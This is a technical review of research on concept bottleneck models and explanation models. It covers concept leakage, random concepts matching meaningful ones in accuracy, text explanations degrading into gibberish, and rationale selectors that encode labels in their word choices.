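The simplest repair for leakage is to round every concept score to 0 or 1. The label predictor then receives the same 1 for "yellow belly" whether the original score was 0.83 or 0.97. But rounding also removes uncertainty, so the score must be 0 or 1 even if a leaf hides the belly. Lockhart and colleagues tried to recover the uncertainty by running the concept predictor many times with random parts of the network switched off, rounding each output and averaging the results. On artificial data where one label went with an undecidable concept, accuracy was 51.9% with plain rounding and 95.2% with averaging. On data where the concept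 was irrelevant, accuracy stayed near 50%, as it should. The method gave almost no benefit on handwritten digits. Averaging also makes uncertainty about whether the belly is yellow evidence for a species, which the concept's name doesn't mention.

Rounding concept scores to zero or one does not by itself guarantee that they carry no extra information. Joint training could still make patterns of zeros and ones encode the species, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless hard concepts carried more information about the images than the researchers had expected.

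Engineers can also increase $\lambda$, which penalizes distorted concept scores more heavily. In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, this reduced leakage in soft models but did not eliminate it, and very high values interfered with learning the task. On one artificial dataset with $\lambda$ at 10 or above, only three of five training runs exceeded 90% accuracy.

Independent training keeps the label predictor from learning to use a concept score of 0.83 as a sign of a warbler, but it also keeps it from learning to correct for the concept predictor's mistakes. The resulting loss of accuracy is larger when the concept list is short.

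The remaining option is to give the missing information its own path. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) proposes a side channel for whatever the concepts leave out, along with a concept predictor that accounts for relations between concepts. Training is then less likely to put extra information in the named scores. But Parisini and colleagues point out that the model may rely on the side channel so heavily that it bypasses the concepts, and Debot and Marra's experiments suggest that this is a real risk.

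### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, although all these repairs treat it as a defect. Annotators rarely know in advance every concept a task will need, and labelling is expensive, so real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A model whose list lacks "scales", for example, will have difficulty recognising reptiles. A model limited to the listed concepts will therefore be inaccurate, and few people will adopt an inaccurate model for its explanations. Designers must either let concept scores carry other information or give up CBMs for most practical tasks.

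The paper calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's internal representation divides into a part $\bar C_i$, which a user overwrites when correcting the concept, and a residual $R_i$. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the label, $C$ the true concepts and $R$ all the residuals together. *Sufficiency* requires

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C),$$

so that the residuals contain everything the input reveals about the label beyond the concepts. *Localization* requires that whatever concept $i$ itself contributes to the label sits in $\bar C_i$, where the user can change it. A correction then changes the concept without destroying the other information.

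To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that measures the label loss when every concept is set to its true value. The model has to predict well after every concept is corrected, so it cannot store essential information where corrections would erase it. The paper proves that minimising this term achieves sufficiency, provided that localization already holds and the label predictor is flexible enough. It only hypothesises that training leads to localization, on the grounds that training favours simple solutions and a localized one is simpler. Some evidence supports this hypothesis. An ordinary network trained with the extra term but no concept loss learned to respond sensibly to corrections, and the units standing in for the concepts came to track them moderately well.

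The main comparison uses the bird dataset with 22 of its 112 concepts. The leaky model is a hybrid CBM, whose label predictor receives the 22 concept scores and 500 unnamed activations. With the extra training term, it identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, against 47.6% for an independently trained CBM, and its concept scores were about as good. It also responded better to corrections, and after several it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected. Without the extra term, large hybrids barely improved when users corrected their concepts, so the benefit depends on the training method as well as on the extra information.

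Espinosa Zarlenga then checked how the two label predictors used the concepts by comparing the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. The hybrid shared an average of 4.31 of the five with the independent model, close to the 4.45 that two independent models shared with each other. A hybrid without the extra term shared only 2.01. The named concepts evidently remained important even with 500 alternatives available.

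This is strong evidence against the claim that leakage always makes a CBM impossible to correct. It is less clear how much of the 26-point gain reflects missing concepts. Parisini and colleagues trained a label predictor on the true values of a similar selection of 22 bird concepts, and it reached 83.6% accuracy. If the two selections are comparable, much of the independent model's shortfall comes from its errors in detecting the listed concepts and its inability to compensate for them. The unnamed activations may therefore be compensating for detection errors as much as for missing concepts.

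The hybrid is also easier to defend than a joint model that encodes the species in the score for "yellow belly", because the hybrid's extra information has a separate path, called a side channel here. The paper reports that the extra term also made joint models with unbounded scores respond to corrections, but a user would still misread those models' individual scores.

The paper answers critics who take "interpretable" to mean that the concept predictions are accurate, that corrections improve the answer, or that the label predictor gives weight to sensible concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga considers broader complaints about interpretability unfalsifiable unless critics say what they mean. Parisini and colleagues do give a definition, under which a CBM is interpretable if its output can be traced uniquely to the levels of meaningful concepts. The hybrid fails this test because two birds with identical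 concept scores can get different species labels depending on 500 other numbers that people cannot interpret.

In some designs, even a good response to corrections can be misleading. Concept embedding models keep two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects between them. Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five datasets, the vector for the concept's true state carried more information about the label than the other. A correction may therefore help partly because it selects the vector with more information about the label, rather than because the model has learned the concept. This objection does not apply to the hybrid, whose concepts are single scores.

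Finally, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that partial explanations are still useful. Experts often explain their own decisions only in part, and an incomplete list of concepts cannot capture everything that makes a bird a flycatcher, even in a model without leakage. But a list that describes the bird incompletely can still explain the model's answer completely. If a CBM predicts only from 22 hard scores, those scores fully account for its answer, even when it is wrong. The hybrid's scores account for only a share of its answer, and the user cannot see how large that share is. The hybrid is probably the better tool for a birdwatcher who mainly wants the right species and a way to correct the model. A doctor deciding whether to trust a particular recommendation needs to know what it depended on, and the hybrid's greater accuracy does not provide that information.

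The defence also does not address whether each concept score comes from the right part of the image, and it does not dispute the concern that leaked information includes spurious cues, which may fail when conditions change. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concern as legitimate but regards it as a problem of neural networks in general. That may be so, but people often choose a CBM because they hope its concepts will expose such cues, and a cue carried by an unnamed activation stays hidden.

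## Why do random or irrelevant concepts reach high accuracy?

Leakage adds information to the score of a real concept, but some CBMs are just as accurate when their concepts mean nothing. Tapli and colleagues trained CBMs on ImageNet100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, using strings of random letters as concepts. One explanation listed "psybxtfoxqxlw", "hboxpfschan" and "yeoxs". Accuracy was above 85%, compared with 1% for guessing. It was also above 85% with concepts from Roman law, where one explanation listed "jurisprudentes", "record" and "handle".

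The random set had 2,500 strings of 5 to 14 letters. For the Roman set, the researchers extracted the nouns, adjectives and verbs from the Wikipedia page on Roman law and removed words with similar meanings. The remaining words included legal terms such as "mancipatio", a ritual for transferring property, and ordinary words such as "emperors" and "normal". For comparison, they used the 4,751 concepts that GPT-3 had written for the same classes, following the label-free design of Oikarinen and colleagues.

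The models followed the same design, with a linear concept layer and label predictor on top of a fixed image network (ResNet-50). The concept layer learned to approximate the similarity scores of SAIL, which compares images and texts as CLIP does. Even "yeoxs" has a similarity score because SAIL's text encoder turns any string into a vector. The score means nothing to a reader, but it depends on the photograph in a consistent way, so the label predictor can learn from it. The choice of concept list made almost no difference to these models' accuracy on ImageNet100 or Places365, a dataset of place photographs.

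### How two linear layers become one

The cause is simple algebra. Let $a$ be the image network's activations for a photograph, $W_c$ the weights of the concept layer and $W_f$ those of the label predictor. Leaving out constants, the model computes

$$W_f(W_c\,a)=(W_fW_c)\,a=W a,$$

which is what an ordinary linear classifier computes from the activations without any concepts. If some choice of $W_f$ makes $W$ equal to the weights of a good linear classifier, the CBM can match that classifier's accuracy whatever its concepts are called. Training the concept layer first and the label predictor afterwards doesn't prevent this. On ImageNet100, a linear classifier without concepts reached 91.3%, and Tapli and colleagues report 88.0% for a linear CBM with GPT-3's concepts.

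Suppose a network describes a photograph with only two activations, $a=(2,1)$, and a linear classifier scores the class "robin" with weights $(1,-1)$. Its output is $2-1=1$. Now insert two concepts, "mancipatio" and "emperors", with arbitrary weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The photograph scores 3 for "mancipatio" and 1 for "emperors". A label predictor with weights $(0,1)$ gives $0\cdot3+1\cdot1=1$, which matches the original output. The same is true for every other photograph, because the "emperors" score is always the first activation minus the second. A user would see "emperors" given as the reason for the robin prediction.

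The concept weights don't need to include the robin's own weights as a row, as they do here. With rows $(1,2)$ and $(3,1)$, the scores would be 4 and 7, and label weights of $-0.8$ and $0.6$ would again give 1.

The method fails if the concept layer loses a direction needed for the task. With rows $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, both scores depend only on the sum of the activations. The photographs $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ then receive the same scores, 3 and 6, so no label predictor can tell them apart, although the original classifier gives one of them $1$ and the other $-1$. In general, the label predictor can reproduce a linear classifier if each class's weight vector is a weighted sum of the rows of $W_c$. This is always true when there are as many linearly independent concepts as activations. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 activations, so a list of 2,500 random strings has a good chance of preserving most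 of the information needed for classification.

The label in such a model still depends on the concept scores, because changing any score with a non-zero weight changes the output. Tapli and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the model ignores its concept layer entirely. The same algebra also applies to a linear CBM with excellent concepts. A score that tracks yellow bellies still tracks them even though the two layers could be multiplied together. This means good and meaningless concept lists can be equally accurate, so accuracy can't tell them apart.

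Meaningless concepts also turn up in practice. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) collects examples from concept lists that language models wrote for the bird dataset and that had passed the designers' filters. The label-free CBM's list included "a Mohs hardness of 10", a property of diamonds. Another model's list had "a trackpad or mouse", and a third had "named after anna mary robertson, better known as grandma moses". Several entries described sounds, such as "a loud, harsh cry", which a photograph can't show. A linear label predictor can use the scores for all of these, so a designer who sees good accuracy has no reason to recheck the list.

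### Why fewer concepts than activations can be enough

Schmalwasser and colleagues explain why random concepts can work even when there are fewer of them than activations. They assume that the vectors of $d$ activations lie in a linear subspace of only $m$ dimensions, so each vector can be written as $a=Uz$, where $U$ is a fixed matrix and $z$ is a list of $m$ numbers. They also assume that the original classifier is linear, with weights $W_g$, apart from the final softmax, which turns its outputs into probabilities.

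The last assumption concerns the concepts. There are $K$ of them, with $K\ge m$, and their scores are $c=\sigma(Pa)$. Here $P$ is a matrix of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and $\sigma$ is a reversible function such as tanh, applied to each score. Under these assumptions the following label predictor gives exactly the same predictions as the original classifier:

$$h(c)=\text{softmax}\big(W_g\,U\,(PU)^{\dagger}\,\sigma^{-1}(c)\big).$$

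Read from right to left, the formula first undoes $\sigma$ to obtain $Pa$, which equals $PUz$. The pseudoinverse $(PU)^{\dagger}$ then solves these $K$ equations for the $m$ unknowns in $z$. The solution is unique because random equations are independent with probability 1. Multiplying by $U$ rebuilds the activations, and the original classifier predicts the label from them.

For example, suppose there are three activations and the third is always the sum of the first two, as in $(2,1,3)$. Two arbitrary concepts with meaningless scores can still recover all three activations. The first score might be the first activation plus the third, which gives 5, and the second score might be the second activation minus the third, which gives $-2$. Since the third activation is a sum, the second score is the first activation with its sign reversed, so the first activation is 2. The first score is twice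 the first activation plus the second activation, so the second activation is 1 and the third is 3.

Real activations don't lie exactly in a flat subspace, but evidence suggests they often lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than $d$. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore rely on a version of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about random projections. A random concept score is like a point's position along a randomly chosen line. Two points that are far apart may land close together on one line, but they are unlikely to do so on many, so enough random lines approximately preserve the distances between all the points. The number of lines required grows in proportion to $m$ but only with the logarithm of $d$, and is larger when the surface is strongly curved.

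Two photographs with clearly different activations will therefore still have different scores, so a sufficiently flexible label predictor can learn to distinguish them. A linear predictor may not be able to if the surface is curved. The researchers acknowledge that some networks may not have such low-dimensional activations, and for those they rely on an earlier proof that the expected error approaches zero as the number of random concepts approaches $d$.

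### How accurate random concepts are in practice

To test this, Schmalwasser and colleagues fixed the concept layer at random values and trained only a linear label predictor, with a penalty for using many concepts. They used the bird photographs, CIFAR-100, its ten-class version CIFAR-10 and an artificial dataset of coloured, patterned shapes. As they added random concepts, accuracy rose towards that of the network without a bottleneck. CBMs with the same number of concepts from ConceptNet, GPT-3 or Broden (a dataset with annotated visual concepts) were only marginally more accurate. They also trained a separate linear decoder to rebuild the activations from the random scores, and its error fell steadily as concepts were added, as expected if their explanation is right.

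Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, ran a similar comparison with random phrases from an English dictionary. They scored each phrase by its similarity to the image in CLIP. The version of CLIP they used represents an image as 512 numbers. The meaningful concepts in the table come from LaBo, a CBM that asks a language model for concepts and selects a varied set that helps separate the classes.

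| Dataset | Number of concepts | Random phrases | LaBo's concepts | Linear classifier without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 everyday classes) | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| Birds | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |

On the first three datasets, random phrases came within three points of the meaningful concepts, even though there were fewer phrases than CLIP's 512 dimensions. The 13-point gap on the bird dataset shows that the choice of concepts can matter. Bird species differ in small ways, and phrases about plumage probably preserve those differences better than phrases from a dictionary.

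But part of the gap on the birds may come from LaBo's selection of concepts that suit the task. Wang and Paschke's own tree-structured model helps separate the two effects. It identified 47.1% of the birds with dictionary phrases, 57.5% with phrases about birds picked at random from a language model's suggestions, and 65.8% with the phrases most useful for predicting the species. If these runs are comparable, about ten points came from using phrases about birds and eight from selecting the useful ones.

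However, a useful concept can be irrelevant to the image. In one of Wang and Paschke's examples, a CBM with a sensible list of concepts for CIFAR-10 classified a photograph of a cat partly from "vehicle body paint" and "side doors". Both concepts belonged on the list because CIFAR-10 includes cars and trucks.

### Random words without a trained bottleneck

Random words had already matched the accuracy of meaningful descriptions in zero-shot classification, where a model classifies images without any training on the task. CLIP compares the image with a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a waffle", and chooses the class whose sentence is closest. Accuracy improves if the sentences also include descriptions from GPT-3, such as "which has a round shape", and CLIP's similarity scores are averaged over all the descriptions of a class. Since random words work as well, this improvement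 doesn't show that the descriptions help because they name visual features of the class.

In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) introduced WaffleCLIP, which replaces GPT-3's descriptions with random words such as "foot loud" or random characters such as "jmhj, !J#m". Average accuracy over eight datasets was 57.34% with the class name alone, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% with random text. With two other image networks, GPT-3's descriptions beat random text by 0.2 and 0.6 points.

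This differs from a CBM with random concepts because every sentence still contained the class name, which accounts for nearly all of the accuracy. It also had no label predictor to learn what the random words indicated, so they couldn't act as a code for the class. The improvement of about 1.2 points seems to come from averaging over many variations of a sentence, which gives a steadier estimate of where a class lies in CLIP's vector space. When Roth and colleagues used only the best-matching description for each class instead of the average, accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below the 55.01% for class names alone.

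The meaning of the descriptions evidently affected CLIP's accuracy on at least some of the datasets. When the researchers gave each class the descriptions of a different class, average accuracy fell to 55.03%, which is worse than using no descriptions. But swapping descriptions between bird species barely changed accuracy, which was 52.47% with the right descriptions and 52.52% with the wrong ones. GPT-3's bird descriptions had improved on the class names by 1.2 points, but that improvement can't have depended on matching each species with its own description.

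In another test, Roth and colleagues added a general category to each sentence, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle". This raised average accuracy from 57.34% to 58.96%, and the right category usually helped more than a wrong one. The birds were again an exception, as accuracy was 52.23% with "bird" and 52.62% with "land use", a category meant for satellite images. WaffleCLIP therefore shows that descriptions can improve accuracy for reasons other than their meaning, though it doesn't show that a trained model can decode meaningless concepts.

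### Do the repairs make accuracy more informative?

If random concepts work because a label predictor can combine so many of them, a designer can limit how many it uses at once. Wang and Paschke do this by arranging the classes in a tree. Their model might first decide between animals and vehicles, then between kinds of animal, using a separate small set of concepts for each decision. On CIFAR-10, replacing meaningful concepts with random phrases lowered the tree's accuracy from 91.6% to 76.5%, whereas an ordinary CBM still reached 89.2% with them.

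The protection depends on keeping each decision's set of phrases small. When every decision in the tree had as many random phrases as the whole ordinary CBM, the two were about equally accurate. On TinyImageNet the tree still reached 64.9% with random phrases, only six points below its result with meaningful ones. The tree could also apply meaningful concepts that didn't fit the image. For a photograph of a belted kingfisher, it reported "orange streaks" that weren't there.

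The concept encoder is the part of the model that computes the concept scores. Tapli and colleagues replace its single linear layer with two linear layers separated by a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. On ImageNet100, this model was about 85.5% accurate with GPT-3's concepts but roughly 25 points less accurate with random strings. Its accuracy with random strings also varied more over ten training runs. They say the change "ensures that model accuracy faithfully reflects concept relevance".

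The results support the weaker claim that a designer who trains the model with both concept lists can see which suits the dataset better, since accuracy now depends on the list. But an accuracy of about 60% with random strings is still far above the 1% expected from guessing. By Fano's inequality, the scores for those strings must carry at least about 3.0 of the 6.6 bits needed to identify the class. If a designer reported 60% accuracy on a comparable task without a random-concept baseline, a reader couldn't tell whether the concepts were relevant.

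The ReLU doesn't fully prevent the layers from merging, either. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights of the encoder's two layers and $r$ is the ReLU, the model computes

$$W_f\big(W_2\,r(W_1a)\big)=(W_fW_2)\,r(W_1a).$$

The layer that produces the concept scores still merges with the label predictor into one linear classifier on the ReLU's outputs. The paper's abstract puts the non-linear step between the concept scores and the classifier, which would prevent this merger, but the detailed description puts it inside the encoder. The lower accuracy with random strings must therefore have another cause. The encoder's first layer probably keeps less of the information that distinguishes the classes because it learned to predict meaningless scores.

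Non-linearity alone also does not necessarily stop the label predictor from recovering the activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues' predictor recovers them exactly even after the scores pass through tanh, provided that it can undo the tanh.

Comparing a relevant list with a random one can't reveal whether concepts have been relabelled either. If someone swapped the names "a bright orange breast" and "pasta" after training, the list would contain the same names and be as relevant to the dataset as before.

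The way the model was trained is a further complication. Without other changes, the non-linear encoder lowered accuracy with GPT-3's concepts from 88.0% to 82.3%. To recover some of the loss, Tapli and colleagues used distillation, training the label predictor to imitate the linear classifier that works directly from the activations. Accuracy rose to about 85.5%. They also trained the non-linear model in the random-string experiment this way. Distillation rewards the label predictor for reproducing the decisions of a classifier that uses no concepts, and the predictor can use any information in the scores to do so.

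Tapli and colleagues say that the concepts their distilled models rely on most look highly relevant, but they acknowledge that researchers still need to check these models for leakage and for label information beyond the named concepts. Their examples give some reason for doubt. The robin's leading concepts were sensible, but the top five for a pedestal included both "a tall, upright stature" and "a small stature". For the cactus wren, a brown bird, the model relied on "a large, green head".

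## How can text explanations turn into gibberish while accuracy holds?

Tapli and colleagues deliberately gave their models random strings, but in a text-explanation model, training itself can turn good descriptions into nonsense. When Yamaguchi and Nishida trained the XBM without their safeguard, explanation distillation, it wrote a row of 2s for the flycatcher. On ImageNet, a model whose text had broken down in the same way was slightly more accurate than an ordinary image classifier.

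### How the XBM learns from labels

The XBM has an image encoder, a text decoder and a label predictor. The encoder turns a photograph into a numerical representation, and the decoder uses it to write a sentence one token at a time. In the main version, both come from BLIP, a model already trained to caption images. The label predictor is a version of BERT with extra layers that combine the sentence with the encoder's representation. Training adjusts all three parts together.

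Word choice is an obstacle to this. Suppose the decoder gives "green" a probability of 0.5, "yellow" 0.3 and "brown" 0.2, and then picks one. A slight change in its weights will usually leave the pick unchanged, so a wrong label gives no indication of how to adjust them. The XBM gets around this with Gumbel-softmax sampling, which replaces the single word with a blend. If $p_w$ is the probability of word $w$ and $n_w$ is random noise, the share of $w$ in the blend is

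$$\frac{\exp\big((\ln p_w+n_w)/\tau\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\ln p_v+n_v)/\tau\big)}.$$

The noise makes the choice random, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much one word dominates. Without noise, the three colours would have shares of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 at $\tau=10$, but at $\tau=0.1$ "green" would take more than 99%. The shares change smoothly with the decoder's probabilities, so the error signal from the label can pass back through the words into the captioner. Training starts at $\tau=10$ and gradually lowers it, so the word choices can vary early and settle later. At test time the decoder writes actual words using beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences and returns the most probable.

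The training objective is $L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda R_{\text{int}}$, where the label loss $L_{\text{cls}}$ depends only on whether the final label is right. A sentence and a code for that sentence can therefore give the same label loss, as in the relabelling argument, and text with no information may barely raise it when the label predictor also receives the image. The decoder writes English at first because BLIP learned from captions, but nothing in $L_{\text{cls}}$ keeps it writing English once the label loss changes its weights. Yamaguchi and Nishida treat this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new task.

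Explanation distillation, $R_{\text{int}}$, supplies the missing pull. A frozen copy of the original captioner writes a reference caption $e$ for each training image $x$, and the penalty is

$$R_{\text{int}}\approx-\sum_l \ln p(e_l\mid x,e_{<l}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the decoder in training gives to each token of the reference caption after the tokens before it. If the decoder gives "bird" a probability of 0.5 where the reference says "bird", that word adds 0.69 to the penalty. If it puts nearly everything on "2" and leaves 0.001 for "bird", the word adds 6.9. Ideally the penalty would compare the two captioners' probabilities for every possible sentence, using a measure called the KL divergence. That is impractical to compute, so a single caption stands in for all of them.

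When $\lambda$ has its usual value of 0.1, the decoder can still add details that help predict the label. For example, it added the words "small green and yellow" to the flycatcher's caption and a mention of the yellow beak to the captions for a California gull. But the frozen captioner has no information about the classification task, so its captions train the decoder to keep describing photographs in English, not to report the reasons for a prediction.

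### What happened without distillation

Yamaguchi and Nishida trained the same model with and without $R_{\text{int}}$ on four datasets. CLIP-Score measures how well the text matches the image (higher is better), and perplexity measures how unusual the text is as English (lower is better).

| Dataset | Ordinary network, accuracy | XBM, accuracy | XBM without distillation, accuracy | CLIP-Score, with and without | Perplexity, with and without |
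|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 77.9% | 74.1% | 70.8% | 0.715, 0.473 | 130, 323 |
| Birds | 83.5% | 81.0% | 61.9% | 0.794, 0.514 | 167, 431 |
| Cars | 90.1% | 89.5% | 86.6% | 0.717, 0.479 | 132, 415 |
| ImageNet | 65.2% | 67.8% | 66.6% | 0.792, 0.502 | 123, 517 |

Losing readable text lowered accuracy by little more than one point on ImageNet, about three on aircraft and cars, and 19 on birds. The paper does not explain the larger drop on birds. Accuracy therefore doesn't always hold when the text becomes gibberish, and a designer working on the birds would have had reason to suspect a problem, while one who saw only the 66.6% accuracy on ImageNet would not.

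Choosing a model by accuracy could even mean choosing one that writes gibberish. When the researchers left BLIP's captions unchanged and trained a label predictor on the captions and the image, accuracy was 45.2% on aircraft, 80.5% on cars and 56.0% on ImageNet. The models that wrote gibberish were more accurate on all three datasets, probably because training had also adapted their image encoders to the task. The model with readable captions was more accurate only on birds, at 68.0%.

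The label loss does not seem to favour nonsense over English, however, since even weak pressure towards English was enough to prevent gibberish. On the cars, setting $\lambda$ to 0.01 restored the CLIP-Score to 0.716, and accuracy was 89.2%. At $\lambda=1$ the text was more fluent still, but accuracy fell to 87.6%, only a point above the model that wrote gibberish.

It is less clear whether the gibberish was a code. The row of 2s came from the model trained on birds, and the repeated "when" came from a separate model trained on ImageNet. The bird model's text gives the label predictor no information if it is 2s for every photograph, but it may carry a lot if it is 2s for flycatchers and something else for gulls. The paper shows one broken explanation from each model, so either could be true. Counting the different outputs for each species would help settle the question.

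### What CLIP-Score and perplexity can detect

CLIP-Score is based on the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the text. It is high when CLIP places the two in nearly the same direction. Perplexity comes from a separate language model, in this case GPT-2. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\ln P(e_l\mid e_{<l})\Big),$$

where $P$ is the probability that GPT-2 gives to each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 100 means that the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens.

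In another of Yamaguchi and Nishida's experiments on the birds, tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary had a CLIP-Score of 0.450 and a perplexity of 4,631, while descriptions written by people had 0.818 and 104.5. The gibberish, at 0.514 and 431, was close to random tokens on CLIP-Score but much closer to human writing on perplexity, probably because it was repetitive. After a dozen 2s, another 2 is easy to predict, so perplexity understates this kind of collapse.

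Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a sentence fits the picture. The researchers replaced explanation distillation with L2SP, a penalty that keeps a network's weights close to their starting values. On the cars, the text had a perplexity of 159, slightly better than the original captions' 169. Its CLIP-Score was 0.506, barely above the gibberish's 0.479, yet the model was 87.5% accurate. If those scores are right, the model wrote passably fluent text that had little to do with the cars.

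*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* found the same gap in 2019. Its models translated through an intermediate language and received a reward for the final translation. The paper reports that adding a reward for fluent intermediate text reduced the damage somewhat, but the text still did not keep its meaning.

CLIP-Score can catch a fluent description of the wrong object, but it also gives high scores to accurate descriptions that don't help with the task. BLIP's original bird captions scored 0.754, close to the XBM's 0.794, but a label predictor that received only BLIP's captions identified 5.5% of the species. CLIP-Score also doesn't involve the label predictor, so the score is the same whether the text determined the prediction or had no effect on it.

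Small differences in either score deserve some caution. The paper reports perplexities of 236.8 and 100.8 for two sets of ImageNet captions that should have been identical, since both came from the same frozen captioner and only the label predictor after it differed.

### How much the text contributes without the image

In every gibberish result above, the label predictor also received the image. The text-only variants, which use BLIP or the much larger LLaVA as the captioner, show a contrast on the other datasets similar to the one on ImageNet. Here, "original captions" are captions from a captioner not trained on the task.

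| Dataset | BLIP, original captions only | XBM with BLIP, text only | XBM with BLIP, text and image | LLaVA, original captions only | XBM with LLaVA, text only | XBM with LLaVA, text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 4.0% | 24.4% | 74.1% | 59.2% | 64.1% | 78.8% |
| Birds | 5.5% | 19.5% | 81.0% | 75.2% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Cars | 8.0% | 27.6% | 89.5% | 83.5% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet | 10.0% | 18.3% | 67.8% | 64.0% | 71.4% | 73.0% |

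With BLIP, even readable text carried only a small part of the information needed to predict the label. By Fano's inequality, 19.5% accuracy on 200 bird species guarantees about 0.8 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify the species. The image could supply the rest, which is probably why turning the sentences into nonsense reduced accuracy so little on three of the datasets.

LLaVA's text is far better evidence. Its sentences alone give 80.9% accuracy, so they must carry at least 5.5 bits of information about the species. Most of that information comes from the captioner rather than the XBM's training, since LLaVA's original captions already gave 75.2%. Some of it may also come from captions that name the bird. Cagliyan and colleagues removed class names, but Yamaguchi and Nishida don't report doing so.

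All these text-only XBMs were trained with explanation distillation. Neither the main paper nor its appendices report a text-only run without it, which would be the most direct test of whether gibberish can carry the label. If accuracy stayed high in that run, the 2s and "when"s would have to encode the label. If it fell to chance, the ablation would show only that a model can classify images without using its gibberish text. A test that needs less compute would be to train a new label predictor on only the text from the existing gibberish models.

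### Do interventions make the explanations reliable?

Yamaguchi and Nishida offer a different kind of evidence that the XBM's text matters. At test time, they replaced the sentences in the trained bird model, which used both text and image. Accuracy fell from 81.0% to 44.4% with random tokens of the same length, and rose to 82.2% with descriptions that people had written for the photographs. They conclude that the prediction largely depends on the content of the explanation, and that the explanation is therefore reliable.

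The fall of nearly 37 points shows that the label predictor doesn't ignore its text input. But even with random tokens as text, the model identified many more birds from the image than the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species. The fall also probably overstates how much information the sentences supplied. An ordinary network reached 83.5% from the photographs with no text, while the text-only version of the XBM reached only 19.5% from its sentences. Random tokens are also unlike anything in the label predictor's training data, so they may have disrupted its use of the image as well as removing the description.

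A private code such as "dax" for cardinals would pass this test too, because replacing it with random tokens would also lower accuracy. The drop shows that the prediction depends on the words, but not what they mean.

The human descriptions are more informative, because a label predictor that relied heavily on a private code should do badly with ordinary English. This one did slightly better with the human descriptions than with the model's own sentences, which is good evidence that the distilled model does not rely heavily on such a code. It is weaker evidence that the model understood the descriptions, since the label predictor might need only a normal-looking sentence about a bird and take the species from the photograph. Pairing a photograph of a flycatcher with a description of a cardinal would show whether the prediction follows the photograph or the text. The researchers did not report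 any interventions on the gibberish models, where the result would have been hard to predict.

### Earlier models that signalled with punctuation

Researchers met the same problem in models that select words, before models could write useful captions. In this design, which Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced in 2016, a selector picks a few words, called the rationale, from a document, and a predictor classifies the document from those words alone. Neither part learns from examples of good rationales, so only the labels and limits on length guide the selection.

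Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, describe a failure they call degeneration. If the selector can predict the label itself, it can signal that label to the predictor by picking the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one, or a comma for negative and a full stop for positive. The predictor learns the signal, so accuracy is excellent and the rationale is very short.

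Their clearest evidence comes from beer reviews, where the task was to judge opinions of a beer's appearance. They built an "introspective" selector that first predicted the label from the whole review and then used that prediction to choose words. With 10% of the words selected, accuracy rose from 82.1% for the 2016 design to 87.1%, close to the 87.6% from the full text. But the share of selected words that human annotators had also marked fell from 86.1% to 68.4%.

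They also trained another predictor on the words that each selector had left out. On shorter reviews that dealt only with appearance, the results were:

| How the words were chosen | Accuracy from the selected words | Accuracy from the remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| 2016 design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Introspective selector | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Introspective selector, with a penalty for leaving evidence behind | 85.3% | 73.6% |

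The introspective selector removed no more evidence from the reviews than a random choice did, and perhaps slightly less. Yet the predictor trained with it was nearly 13 points more accurate on its words than on randomly chosen ones. The most likely explanation is that the selector's word choices encoded the label. The predictor had no side channel, so this result comes closer than the XBM's ablation to showing that nearly meaningless text can support high accuracy on its own. However, the selector started from a ready-made prediction of the label, which made a code unusually easy to learn.

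The penalty in the last row comes from a second predictor, which tries to classify the review from the unselected words. The selector has to make that difficult while still helping the first predictor. This forces it to include the real evidence in the rationale, but lowers accuracy by 1.7 points.

Degeneration did lower accuracy in another experiment by Yu and colleagues. They trained the 2016 design on unbalanced beer reviews with a strict limit on length, and it tended to select colour words. From a review that praised a beer's "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it picked only "dark-brown/black color". They suspect that the selector used colours as a code, with one set for good reviews and another for bad. Accuracy on new reviews was 76.4%, against 82.3% from the full text, which they take as a sign that the code did not generalise. The birds may be a similar case, but accuracy alone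 cannot distinguish a poor code from a poor classifier.

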